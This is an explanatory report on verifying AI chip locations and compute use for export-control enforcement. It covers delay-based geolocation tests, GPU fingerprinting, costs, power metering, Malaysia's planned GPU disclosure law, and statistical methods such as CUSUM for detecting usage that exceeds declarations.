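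In each of these situations, the software should open one case for the site rather than 200 or 1,000 separate ones. The chips share a building, a power supply and a network connection, so their readings are not independent evidence.

Location is only one way to group chips. IAPS suggests that regulators would probably prefer to watch groups with something in common, such as the same buyer or shipping company. Suppose 20 sites in four countries each lose ten chips in a month. Each loss might look like routine retirement, but if all 200 chips came through the same reseller, an auditor would want to talk to that reseller.

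If a chip has never responded, timing cannot show whether it is sitting in a warehouse or was diverted during shipping. The registry's expected installation date at least limits how long the monitor should wait before following up.

### Accuracy in tests

Kohls and Diaz tested how well timing can locate 943 ordinary servers in Europe that belong to Nym, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. They estimated each server's position from its message delays to 40 or 80 others. The median error was 60 km, but the average was 178 km because a minority of servers were placed very far from their reported locations. Some of the error may come from the reported locations themselves, since operators reported their own towns and the researchers used the centre of each town as the true position.

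A confidence score helped to separate good estimates from bad ones. About two-thirds of the servers passed it, with a median error of 55 km, compared with 256 km for the rest. In a simulation of 1,000 servers across 15 European countries under more difficult conditions, the median error rose to 103 km, and the system identified the right country 92% of the time. At that rate, it would place 8% of compliant chips in the wrong country, which is far too many to justify flagging a chip on a single estimate.

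These estimates use typical internet speeds to find the most likely location, so they are more precise than the caps described earlier but can be wrong. A cap only rules out places that a signal could not have reached in time, so an accurate measurement never rules out the true location. The IAPS brief proposes something in between. Landmarks would time messages to one another to produce a curve of distance against delay that covers about 95% of the results. The other 5% fall outside the curve, so using more landmarks makes an error more likely. If ten landmarks each had an independent 5% chance of setting too tight a limit, the chance that at least one wrongly excluded the true location would be about 40%. The brief favours a method that still works when some landmarks are unreliable.

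*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) came closer to the real task by locating rented GPU servers, including one with a B200. It used public measurement devices as landmarks and applied the fibre cap. For each server, it also tested whether the delays ruled out 11 false locations around the world.

| Server | Landmarks used | Tightest limit from one landmark | Distance from declared site | False locations ruled out |
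|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Continental precision only | 9 of 11 |
| With a V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km | 11 of 11 |
| With a B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km | 11 of 11 |

Having one landmark close to the chip matters more than the number of landmarks. The B200 result depended heavily on one nearby landmark that received an answer in 0.79 ms. In the Sofia test, no landmark gave a tight limit, and the delays could not rule out Reykjavik.

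The B200 test also showed why the landmarks need checking. One of the 169 devices that responded reported a delay of less than a millisecond although its registered position was far away. Its owner had presumably entered the wrong location. Alpay and Alpay discarded the device because it contradicted all the others, but a monitor with only three landmarks might be unable to tell which one is wrong.

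These results are encouraging for checking whether a chip is in China. They give less evidence about whether the method can tell which side of a border a chip is on, because the false locations listed for the Sofia test were mostly on other continents. The B200 test also timed a network port on the server rather than a signed answer from the GPU, so it left out the signing time.

A test in which AI chips sign their answers would be better evidence, and at least one prototype apparently exists. Avellar and Grunewald say that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100. CAIS Action Fund also says that there are working H100 prototypes, and that the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). Neither source describes the design or gives test results. Without knowing the number of chips, sites and landmarks, and especially the signing time, readers can conclude only that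 an H100 can take part in such an exchange.

Nvidia is developing its own delay-based check for its optional monitoring software. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling* reports that the company planned to start with its Blackwell chips, which have more attestation features than earlier generations. If Nvidia published the system's accuracy across many real sites, those figures would be more useful than any of the tests above.

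### Recognising a chip by its fingerprint

All of this assumes that the secret key has stayed inside the chip. Someone with physical access and expensive laboratory equipment might be able to extract it, then ship the chip abroad and leave another machine to answer in its place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying the chip by small manufacturing differences rather than by its key.

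Their program makes the many small processors inside a GPU race to increase a shared counter. The order in which they reach it differs slightly between GPUs and serves as the fingerprint. A number called a seed changes the conditions of the race, and so changes the fingerprint. Before selling a chip, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for many secret seeds. A landmark could later send one of those seeds and compare the result with the record. An owner could not pass this check by reusing answers to earlier seeds.

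Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented H200s, running it ten times with each of two seeds on every chip, for 480 runs in total. They treated eight of each set of ten runs as the manufacturer's record and the other two as later checks. The closest recorded fingerprint belonged to the right chip 98.8% of the time (95% interval: 97.3% to 99.5%). When they ran the program twice and used the better match, accuracy rose to 100% (95% interval: 98.5% to 100%).

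The sample is small, with only 24 chips, and the intervals appear to treat repeated runs on those chips as independent. A registry could contain a million chips, some of which might have very similar fingerprints. The right chip was also always among the 24 candidates, whereas a real monitor would have to reject chips it had never recorded. The researchers say they still need to test whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes.

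The program's speed is a more basic obstacle to using it for location. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If that time varies by 1%, the difference is 29 ms, or 2,900 km on the fibre cap, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. Tee and Happel recognise that the run time has to be consistent, but they tested only identification, not location. A monitor could time a short signed message and check the fingerprint separately, but it would then need a way to confirm that both answers came from the same machine.

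Alpay and Alpay use another kind of fingerprint, a map of how long each part of a GPU takes to reach different areas of memory. On an RTX 5090, the map barely changed during six hours of heavy use. It also distinguished the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 every time. Those are different products, and distinguishing two chips of the same model is harder. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier studies for the claim that it can be done.

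### What it would cost

IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It expects the system to need several dozen landmarks at most. It calculates, in an estimate it calls extremely tentative, that each landmark would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Fifty landmarks would cost $75,000 to $150,000 to set up and $100,000 to $325,000 a year to run.

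Avellar and Grunewald give much higher figures of up to $1 million to develop the chips' firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. They cite IAPS's paper for these numbers, although the server costs in that paper imply far less. A larger network would explain part of the gap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. At IAPS's prices, running 500 would cost $1 million to $3.25 million a year, which overlaps only the bottom of Avellar and Grunewald's range.

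Even the highest estimate is small next to the value of the chips. For a million chips, $12.5 million a year is $12.50 per chip annually, while CAIS Action Fund's figures for smuggled chips imply a price of roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each. These estimates cover only software and servers, and the larger expense is probably the staff who would have to investigate flags.

Sources disagree more about how long delay-based checks would take to introduce. Avellar and Grunewald include them among the measures that governments and companies could introduce in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates their feasibility as high, but estimates two to four years and describes their precision as relatively low. The shorter estimate seems plausible for a basic check that new chips are not in China. Reliable checks near borders would need more landmarks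 and testing.

### Addresses, satellites and neighbouring chips

The simplest alternative is to look up the internet address from which a chip's server connects. Databases link most addresses to a country, and a lookup costs almost nothing. But the databases are sometimes wrong. Kohls and Diaz cite earlier research on the anonymity network Tor, which found 194 of 6,042 servers (about 3%) in a different country from the one listed. An owner can also make traffic appear to come from another country with a virtual private network (VPN), which forwards it through a server there.

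Network addresses are still useful as a second source. In Alpay and Alpay's Sofia test, the delays fitted both Sofia and Reykjavik, but the server's address belonged to a Bulgarian telecoms company. A monitor could also check the address when delays don't settle where a chip is. If a chip declared in Johor began responding slowly and its address now belonged to a Chinese provider, an auditor would have a much better reason to investigate.

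Satellite positioning is far more precise, with an error of about 3 metres in good conditions, but AI chips sit inside metal racks in large buildings where the signals may not reach them. Ordinary GPS signals are also easy to fake, and IAPS cites researchers who did it with about $200 of equipment. Galileo, the European system, offers signals that a receiver can authenticate, and the IAPS brief suggests using these at sites near borders, where timing works worst. The owner would have to install an antenna, and someone would have to confirm that the chips were in the same place as the antenna, because the reading would only give the antenna's location.

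A monitor could also check that a chip stays beside the same chips. AI chips work in groups joined by fast connections, and Nvidia's attestation already covers some of these groups. Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* describes verifying the H100s in a server together with the switches that connect them, and confirming that the arrangement matches what the owner expects. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest encrypting the connections between chips so that an outside party can verify which ones are working together.

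Neither source presents this as a location check, but it could reduce the number of chips that a landmark needs to time. If eight chips prove that they share a server, timing one of them locates all eight. If someone removed one chip, its absence from the group would reveal this, even if the other seven responded as quickly as before. But the group would still be complete if a smuggler moved the whole server from Johor to Shanghai.

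## Measuring how much compute was used

A chip that passes every location check may still be doing far more work than its user declared. To detect this, the monitor has to measure compute, which is less straightforward than measuring distance because "how much compute" can mean capacity, time or work.

### Capacity, time and work

A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days has a different total for each:

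| Quantity | Question it answers | Total for this customer |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, in TPP | How much computing power can the customer call on at once? | 15.8 million TPP |
| Time, in GPU-hours | How long did the customer have the chips? | 720,000 allocated GPU-hours |
| Work, in total FLOP | How much arithmetic did the chips do? | About 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation |

These totals can change independently. If the chips sit idle all month, the capacity and the allocated GPU-hours stay the same but the work falls to zero. If the customer rents B200s instead, the GPU-hours stay the same but the capacity more than doubles.

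Calculating the work takes four numbers:

total FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

An H100 can do at most 989 teraFLOP (9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP) per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, it does about 4.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second. At that rate, one chip does about 1.03 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), and 1,000 chips do about 1.03 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

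The number of chips and the hours are usually on record somewhere. Utilisation is harder to establish, and the result moves in direct proportion to it:

| Utilisation | Total FLOP for 1,000 H100s over 30 days |
|---|---|
| 30% | 7.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 40% | 1.03 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 50% | 1.28 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

If an auditor assumes 40% when the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the estimate may be off by as much as a quarter in either direction. Better logs of the hours would do almost nothing to reduce this error.

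Utilisation matters most when a rule sets a limit in FLOP. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of Executive Order 14110, since revoked, which required US developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach that total, so nobody would have to measure them carefully. But 100,000 H100s running for 30 days would do 7.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.28 × 10<sup>26</sup> at 50%. Whether the developer had to report would then depend on its utilisation, which only the developer would know.

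The number format can also change the answer by more than the range in the table. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so a job that achieves 40% of the 8-bit peak does about 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the same 720,000 GPU-hours. A declaration that gives a FLOP total or an expected utilisation therefore needs to include the format too.

The other is what counts as work. For most language models, an auditor can estimate the arithmetic in a training run without looking at the chips at all:

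training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. A model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 2.4 trillion tokens needs about 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the customer used 1,000 H100s for 30 days, that total is 39% of what the chips could do at peak speed.

Many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. Recalculating all of them raises the factor of 6 to roughly 8, so a counter on the chip would record about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 52% of the peak. A developer who leaves out the repeated calculations would report 39%, and both figures would be correct. Unless the declaration states whether it includes repeated calculations, the software could mistake this difference for an overrun of a third.

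### The 12 million TPP threshold in chips

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access avoids these problems by setting its threshold in TPP, which is peak speed times bit length. An H100 peaks at 989.5 teraFLOP per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 15,832. Its 8-bit peak is twice as high, but the bit length is half, so the TPP is the same.

BIS did not say how many chips add up to 12 million TPP. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) made its own estimates:

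| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The H100 figure matches TechCrunch's figure of "about 750". The same calculation gives 83 million TPP for the 2,304 B200s that Nscale rented to ByteDance's subsidiary in Norway, almost seven times the threshold.

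An exporter or auditor can check this threshold without a usage meter, because it concerns the capacity that a data centre makes available. A data centre with 758 H100s exceeds it whether the chips run at 50% utilisation or sit idle. The total capacity can be calculated from a contract that gives the number and model of the chips. This figure is also harder to dispute than a FLOP total, because nobody has to agree on a utilisation rate.

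According to The National Law Review, the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share computing resources or workloads, and it includes access through an intermediary. Someone therefore has to add up a customer's chips across sites and accounts, and know which accounts belong to the same parent company. Customers who rent on demand have no fixed number of chips to count, so the provider could cap how many an account can use at once and use that cap as the count.

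An exemption makes the licence requirement depend partly on how the chips are used. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems" such as those of online retailers and social media companies. ByteDance, whose apps choose videos for their users, has an interest in that exemption. If a company claimed it for 2,000 chips, counting the chips would not show whether they were recommending videos or training a language model.

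### Logs, bills, counters and meters

GPU-hours and FLOP do depend on measurement, and the available evidence comes from different hands:

| Evidence | Who controls it | What it reveals about the customer's work | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation logs | The cloud provider, or the owner if it uses its own chips | Size and timing of each job | Count idle chips as if they were working |
| Bills | The provider and the customer, with payment records at a bank | Total purchases | Prices, discounts and unused reservations blur the hours |
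| On-chip counters | The operator, through the chip's software | How hard the chips worked, and sometimes the type of job | Small if the readings are genuine, but the operator can alter them |
| Rack power meter | The data-centre operator | When the equipment was busy | Power is only loosely related to arithmetic |
| Site power meter | The electricity company | Almost nothing | Combines every machine and the cooling |

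Allocation logs are the natural starting point, because cloud providers need them to run their business and the logs record allocated GPU-hours almost exactly. They overstate running hours when customers leave chips idle, but dishonesty is a bigger worry than imprecision. A provider that wants to hide a customer can leave out that customer's entries. The same problem arises when a company uses its own chips, because it writes its own log.

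In a colocation centre, the landlord supplies the building, power and cooling, while tenants bring their own servers. The landlord has the power meter but may have no allocation logs, because the tenants hold them. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, similarly said in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) that colocation operators may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing capacity.

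Bills are harder to falsify because two companies hold copies and a bank records the payment, but they measure spending, so an auditor has to infer the compute. Suppose a customer pays $1.8 million for 720,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 each. An auditor who saw only the payment and guessed a price between $2 and $3 would infer between 600,000 and 900,000 GPU-hours. An itemised invoice removes most of that uncertainty. The invoice does not help when a customer pays for reserved chips that it never switches on, or when a company lends chips to its own subsidiary without charging for them.

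Counters on the chip come closest to measuring work, provided the auditor reads the right one. The figure commonly labelled "GPU utilisation" in monitoring tools is the share of time in which the chip was running any program. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for data can show 100% utilisation while doing 10% of its peak arithmetic. This figure is good enough for counting the hours in which GPUs were running. To calculate FLOP, the auditor needs counters that record the activity of the chip's arithmetic units.

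Nvidia's optional Fleet Intelligence software already collects data on how busy chips are. But counter readings pass through software on the operator's machine, so an operator with full control of that machine could change them before they reach the monitor.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest building the reporting into the hardware, so that a chip could verifiably report how much compute was used without exposing the customer's code or data. They list secure meters and monotonic counters, which can only go up, as possible components. The monitor could subtract a counter's reading on 1 March from its reading on 31 March to get the compute used between those dates. If the chip went offline for two weeks, the counter's next reading would still include the compute used during that time.

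This is still a proposal, and the researchers say its tamper protection may need to withstand attackers as capable as governments. New chip designs also take years to reach data centres, so measuring compute on the H100s and B200s in use today would still rely on ordinary counters and logs.

In their summary of verification methods, Avellar and Grunewald rate audits of the compute that cloud providers supply as novel, moderately effective and relatively invasive. They rate delay-based location checks as highly effective and not invasive. This difference seems about right, because a landmark needs only a signed reply from a chip, while a compute audit depends on business records that the provider would rather keep private.

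### What electricity use can show

Electricity use is the only evidence here that can come from a company with no stake in the chips, but it is also the least specific. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Including its share of the server, network and cooling, a reasonable estimate is about 1.4 kW per chip, so 1,000 chips would use about 1,000 megawatt-hours in 30 days.

Working backwards from electricity to FLOP is much less reliable and gives only an upper limit, as the speed of light does in a location check. At its rated power and full 16-bit speed, an H100 does about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP per joule. If the chips had used all the site's metered electricity at that efficiency, they would have done 5.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, five times the true total in the example. An auditor who knew that half the electricity went to other equipment could lower the limit to 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. These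 limits may be too low, because 8-bit arithmetic would double them and chips often do more FLOP per joule below their rated power.

Power is not much better as a measure of capacity, although BIS has used it as a rough guide. Its May 2025 guidance directed exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, according to The National Law Review. At 1.4 kW per chip, a 10 MW site could hold about 7,000 H100s, or 113 million TPP. If a B200 needs about 2 kW with its share of the overheads, the same site could hold 5,000 of them, or 180 million TPP. Both totals are far above the new threshold, which a customer could exceed with about 1.1 MW of H100s or 0.7 MW of B200s.

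A rack meter is more useful for showing when chips were working. If a customer declared a project for 1 to 30 March and the racks still drew full power on 10 April, someone was using them, and the auditor could ask who without knowing the chips' utilisation.

Missing chips are also harder to detect at larger sites. If 200 H100s disappear from a hall of 1,000, the hall's consumption falls by about 280 kW, or 20%, which is easy to notice. At a 100 MW site, the same loss is less than 0.3% of the total, and a change in the weather could easily alter the cooling load by more than that.

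### Malaysia's planned disclosure duty

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's minister of investment, trade and industry, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that a planned law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. At that point, 55 of the country's 117 approved data-centre projects had begun operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026).

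The duty is not yet in force. The Digital Ministry is drafting the bill and expects to put it before Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. Johari has since said that operators will have to declare only the GPUs that fall under US export controls. His ministry had no details from operators about their Chinese customers. Tan thought this was understandable because operators had never had to disclose such information and most had signed confidentiality agreements.

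On 1 December, Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the United States for the importers' names so that Malaysia can create records and watch for equipment that leaves the country.

Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* finds some merit in using power data to look for smuggling, but notes that chips' actual power draw varies and calls it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips at a site from electricity use alone. Johari had not said whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers, or whether anyone would inspect the sites.

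The exemption for uncontrolled chips also makes power readings harder to interpret, because the electricity meter would measure every machine in the building but the GPU declaration would list only some of them. Suppose a data centre declares 5,000 B200s, which should need about 10 MW, and its meter shows 14 MW. Undeclared B200s could be drawing the other 4 MW, but so could exempt GPUs or ordinary servers.

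A reading that is too low would be much more informative. If the same data centre drew only 1 MW, most of the 5,000 chips could not be running there. They might still be in boxes, or somebody might have sold them. Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. Such a scheme would leave a large gap between imports and power use. Malaysia has restricted the export and transit of high-performance US AI chips since July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), so the data could help it enforce this rule.

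The planned disclosures are therefore better suited to finding diverted chips than to finding undeclared work. Even to find diverted chips, Malaysia would need figures for each building. If a company reported only national totals for imports and electricity, the electricity used by a busy hall could conceal that another hall was empty.

### Telling training from inference

A declaration also states what the compute is for, and some rules depend on that purpose. For instance, a duty to report large training runs would not apply to inference, which is running a trained model to answer users. In principle, software could distinguish training from inference using power readings or on-chip counters, without seeing the customer's code.

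When thousands of chips train one model, they all calculate, exchange results and then start again, often every few seconds. Their power use rises and falls together, and traffic between them is heavy. Occasionally the whole group pauses to save a copy of the model. Chips that serve users work in smaller groups that do not wait for one another, and their load tends to follow the time of day.

Utilisation is another clue to whether chips are training a model or generating text with one. To generate each new token, the chips have to read all the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Eight H100s can read about 26.8 terabytes per second in total, so one pass takes at least 5.2 milliseconds. Each token needs about two FLOP per parameter, or 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP. If the chips generate one token for each of 32 users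 during that pass, they reach only about 11% of their peak, well below the 30% to 50% that a good training run might achieve.

The gap closes when the service is busy. With 128 users at once, the same calculation gives 43%, and the job looks like training on this measure. Reinforcement learning can also be mistaken for inference. Developers have a model attempt many tasks and then train it on the results, so the chips can spend much of the run doing inference to generate text. A classifier that recognises only the older, steadier kind of training would miss a growing share of the training developers now do.

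How often a sensor takes readings matters as much as the method. If a training run repeats its cycle every five seconds, a sensor that takes a reading every second can pick up the pattern. A building's electricity meter that records an average every 15 minutes loses the pattern because each reading combines 180 cycles, along with the power used by every other job in the building. A classifier that was 95% accurate on one-second readings from a single server could be useless on a utility's data. To judge such a result, an auditor would need to know how often the test took readings, whether several jobs shared the meter, and whether the classifier's training data included the same models and chips.

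BIS's exemption for recommender systems would be even harder to check this way. Many of these systems mostly look up stored data about users and products, which looks quite different from training a language model. But newer ones use the same kind of neural network as language models, so their readings could look much the same. The auditor would probably have to ask for the company's own records of the job.

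Detailed readings can also expose trade secrets. A competitor could use the length of each training cycle, the number of chips and their utilisation to help estimate a model's size. O'Gara and colleagues list such leaks of intellectual property among the problems that hardware reporting has to solve. A monitor measuring GPU-hours could avoid most of this risk by collecting one total per customer per day. The operator could keep the second-by-second readings and share them only if an auditor had a reason to ask for them.

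## Comparing measured compute with the declaration

The Johor customer declared 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 GPU-hours, which is the most those chips can supply running 24 hours a day. It can exceed that total only by keeping the chips longer or using chips it did not declare. The software therefore has to add up everything the customer's accounts used, including on undeclared chips.

A customer that declares less than full capacity has more room to exceed its declaration. Suppose a project reserves 700 chips and declares 100,000 running GPU-hours a week. The chips can supply 117,600, so the project could use up to 17.6% more than it declared without using any more chips. It could also do a quarter more arithmetic in the same hours by running the chips at 50% utilisation instead of a declared 40%.

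The 24-hour limit can also help an honest operator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a developer could prove it had not done a large training run by showing that its verified jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centres. If verified jobs took up 115,000 of the 117,600 hours in a week, 2,600 hours would be left for anything else.

### A fixed margin for each week

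The simplest test flags any week when measured hours exceed declared hours by more than a set margin. Suppose the project actually uses 105,000 hours a week, 5% more than it declared, and the weekly measurement has a standard deviation (the typical size of its error) of 3%, or 3,000 hours. The excess of 5,000 hours is then about 1.7 standard deviations.

That is weak evidence, because if the errors follow a normal distribution, an honest project would show an excess that large about one week in 21, or two or three times a year. Raising the margin to 9,000 hours (three standard deviations) would reduce false flags to one in about 14 years. But the project with the 5% excess would then trigger a flag in only 9% of weeks, so the software would take 11 weeks on average to detect it.

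A fixed margin works much better against a sudden jump in use than against a small, steady excess. If the customer ran all 700 chips nonstop for a week, it would use 17,600 more hours than it declared, and the software would almost certainly flag the excess. An extra 5,000 hours a week would be harder to catch, although it would add up to 260,000 hours a year.

### A running total of the excess

Adding up the weeks makes a steady excess easier to see. Over nine weeks, the project uses 45,000 hours more than it declared. If the weekly errors are independent, they partly cancel, as overruns do across many projects, and their combined standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of weeks:

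excess in standard deviations = (weekly excess × weeks) ÷ (weekly error × √weeks)

After nine weeks, the excess is 45,000 ÷ 9,000, or 5 standard deviations. An honest project would almost never show one that large by chance.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, applies this idea without anyone having to choose nine weeks in advance. Each week, the software updates a running total:

new total = old total + measured excess − allowance, or zero if the result is negative

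It flags the project when the total passes a limit. The allowance stops small random errors from building up, and the return to zero stops a customer from saving up unused hours in January to cover overuse in June. A common choice for the allowance is half the excess that the test should detect, which here is 2,500 hours. With a limit of 12,000 hours, the test might run like this:

| Week | Measured excess, in GPU-hours | Running total |
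|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 3,500 |
| 4 | 3,500 | 4,500 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 7 | 7,000 | 14,500 (flag) |

No single week passed the 9,000-hour margin, but the running total passed its limit in week 7. The usual estimate of when a change began is the last point at which the total was zero (*Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs*, 2017). In the table, that was week 2, so the auditor would ask for logs from week 3 onwards.

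If errors are independent and normally distributed, these settings would detect a 5% excess after five or six weeks on average and flag an honest project about once in 75 years. The running total therefore detects an excess of this size sooner than the 9,000-hour margin does, and it raises fewer false flags.

The running total also misses some overuse. A customer that uses 2,000 hours too many every week stays below the allowance and may go unnoticed for years, gaining 104,000 hours a year. A single week with an excess of 10,000 hours would exceed the fixed margin but raise the running total only to 7,500, so it makes sense to run both tests.

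Setting the allowance also requires guessing the size of the overuse. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) applies cumulative sums to nuclear plants and avoids this guess by estimating the size of the change from the data as they arrive. The method keeps separate sums for two kinds of reading, duration and power, and raises an alarm when either passes the limit. A compute monitor could do the same with logged hours and rack power.

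### A meter that is always wrong in the same direction

All of this depends on the errors being independent. If a meter always reads 3% too high, or always 3% too low, each additional week adds the same error, so the total error grows as fast as the total excess.

The table shows how strong the evidence of a 5% excess becomes under three assumptions about the meter. In each case, a single week's error has a standard deviation of 3%. In the middle column, half of that, 1.5%, comes from a constant bias of unknown direction, and the rest comes from errors that change every week.

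| Weeks added together | All errors independent | Partly constant | Entirely constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |

Even in the middle column, the evidence cannot exceed 3.3 standard deviations, however long the monitor collects readings. Halving the bias would strengthen the evidence more than another year of readings would.

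A biased meter can also cause false flags. If it reads 3% high, a project that uses exactly what it declared appears to overuse by 3,000 hours every week, which is more than the 2,500-hour allowance. With the usual weekly errors included, the running total would pass its limit after about 16 weeks on average. If the meter reads 5% low, it hides all of the real excess.

The remedy is to calibrate the meter by running a job of known size and comparing the reading with that size. The monitor could also use the project's first few weeks as a baseline, but if a customer used more compute than declared from the first day, the excess would look normal.

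### Comparing similar projects

The margin and the running total both compare a customer's measured compute with its own declaration, so a customer can defeat them by declaring too much. If a project needs 60,000 hours a week and its owner declares 100,000, the owner can use the other 40,000 for undeclared work.

Similar projects give the auditor an outside standard. One of the methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from the work that the customer says it did and calculates how many chip-hours that work should have taken:

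hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

The auditor can estimate utilisation from what comparable jobs have achieved on comparable clusters. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example needs about 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which should take about 566,000 GPU-hours on H100s at 50% utilisation. If the customer used 720,000 GPU-hours, then 154,000 of them, or 21%, are unexplained.

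The customer may have used those hours for something else, or it may have achieved only 39% utilisation. Both are believable, since the usual range for training language models is 20% to 60%, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that assuming high utilisation could leave honest operators unable to account for their own use. It suggests assuming a level that operators can reach in practice and, if necessary, helping them to reach it. But assuming low utilisation leaves room for cheating. If the auditor accepts 39% and the customer secretly achieves 50%, the customer can use the 154,000 hours for something else.

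A rougher check compares the customer's compute use with what would be expected for its line of business. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biological research lab with unusually high compute use. They add that a sophisticated buyer could evade this check by using a front company.

Comparing projects can also expose a biased meter. If 40 unrelated projects at one site all appear to use 3% more compute than declared, the meter is a more likely cause than 40 dishonest customers. The comparison is least useful when a project is of a new kind, with no similar projects, or when most customers in the group inflate their declarations.

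### What nuclear inspectors do

Nuclear inspectors have a much older version of this problem. Under nuclear material accountancy, a plant keeps books of the uranium or plutonium it receives and ships, and periodically measures what it has in stock. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency, IAEA (2022), calls the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = (beginning stock + increases − decreases) − ending stock

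Suppose a plant begins with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg. It should have 250 kg left, according to its records. If the plant measures 246 kg, the MUF is 4 kg.

Whether 4 kg is alarming depends on the kind of plant. MUF should be zero where the material comes in countable items such as fuel assemblies, and any other result should be investigated. Plants that handle powders and liquids rarely get exactly zero, because every measurement has some error. The IAEA's expected uncertainty is 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. One per cent of 1,000 kg is 10 kg, so a loss of 4 kg would be within the expected uncertainty for reprocessing.

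The IAEA also adds up MUF over several periods, much as the running total does for compute, and some errors then cancel. The ending stock of one period is the beginning stock of the next, so measuring it too high lowers the first MUF and raises the second. Errors cancel in the same way when a usage log counts Sunday night's hours in the following week.

Two other nuclear practices would transfer well to compute monitoring. When one site ships material to another, both measure it, and the IAEA tracks any difference between the two measurements. A cloud provider's log and the customer's record of its jobs could serve as the two measurements. Inspectors also choose their methods to suit the kind of loss. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes quick, rough measurements of many containers to find a large loss from a few, and more precise measurements of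 a random sample to find small losses from many. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detection. A compute monitor could combine both methods by running a quick test on every project each week and examining a random few in detail.

The comparison with nuclear material accounting works well for the chips themselves, which an inspector can count like fuel assemblies. It fails for compute because the last term of the equation, the ending stock, does not exist. Plutonium that a plant has not shipped is still in the building, where an inspector can weigh it again. GPU-hours cannot be stored, whether or not they are used, so an auditor who doubts the log for March cannot measure that month's compute again.

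A chip leaves less evidence of its past use than a nuclear reactor does, because it has no spent fuel to examine. According to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019), inspectors mainly check a reactor's declared operation by examining its fuel before and after use, and they monitor only a few research reactors in real time.

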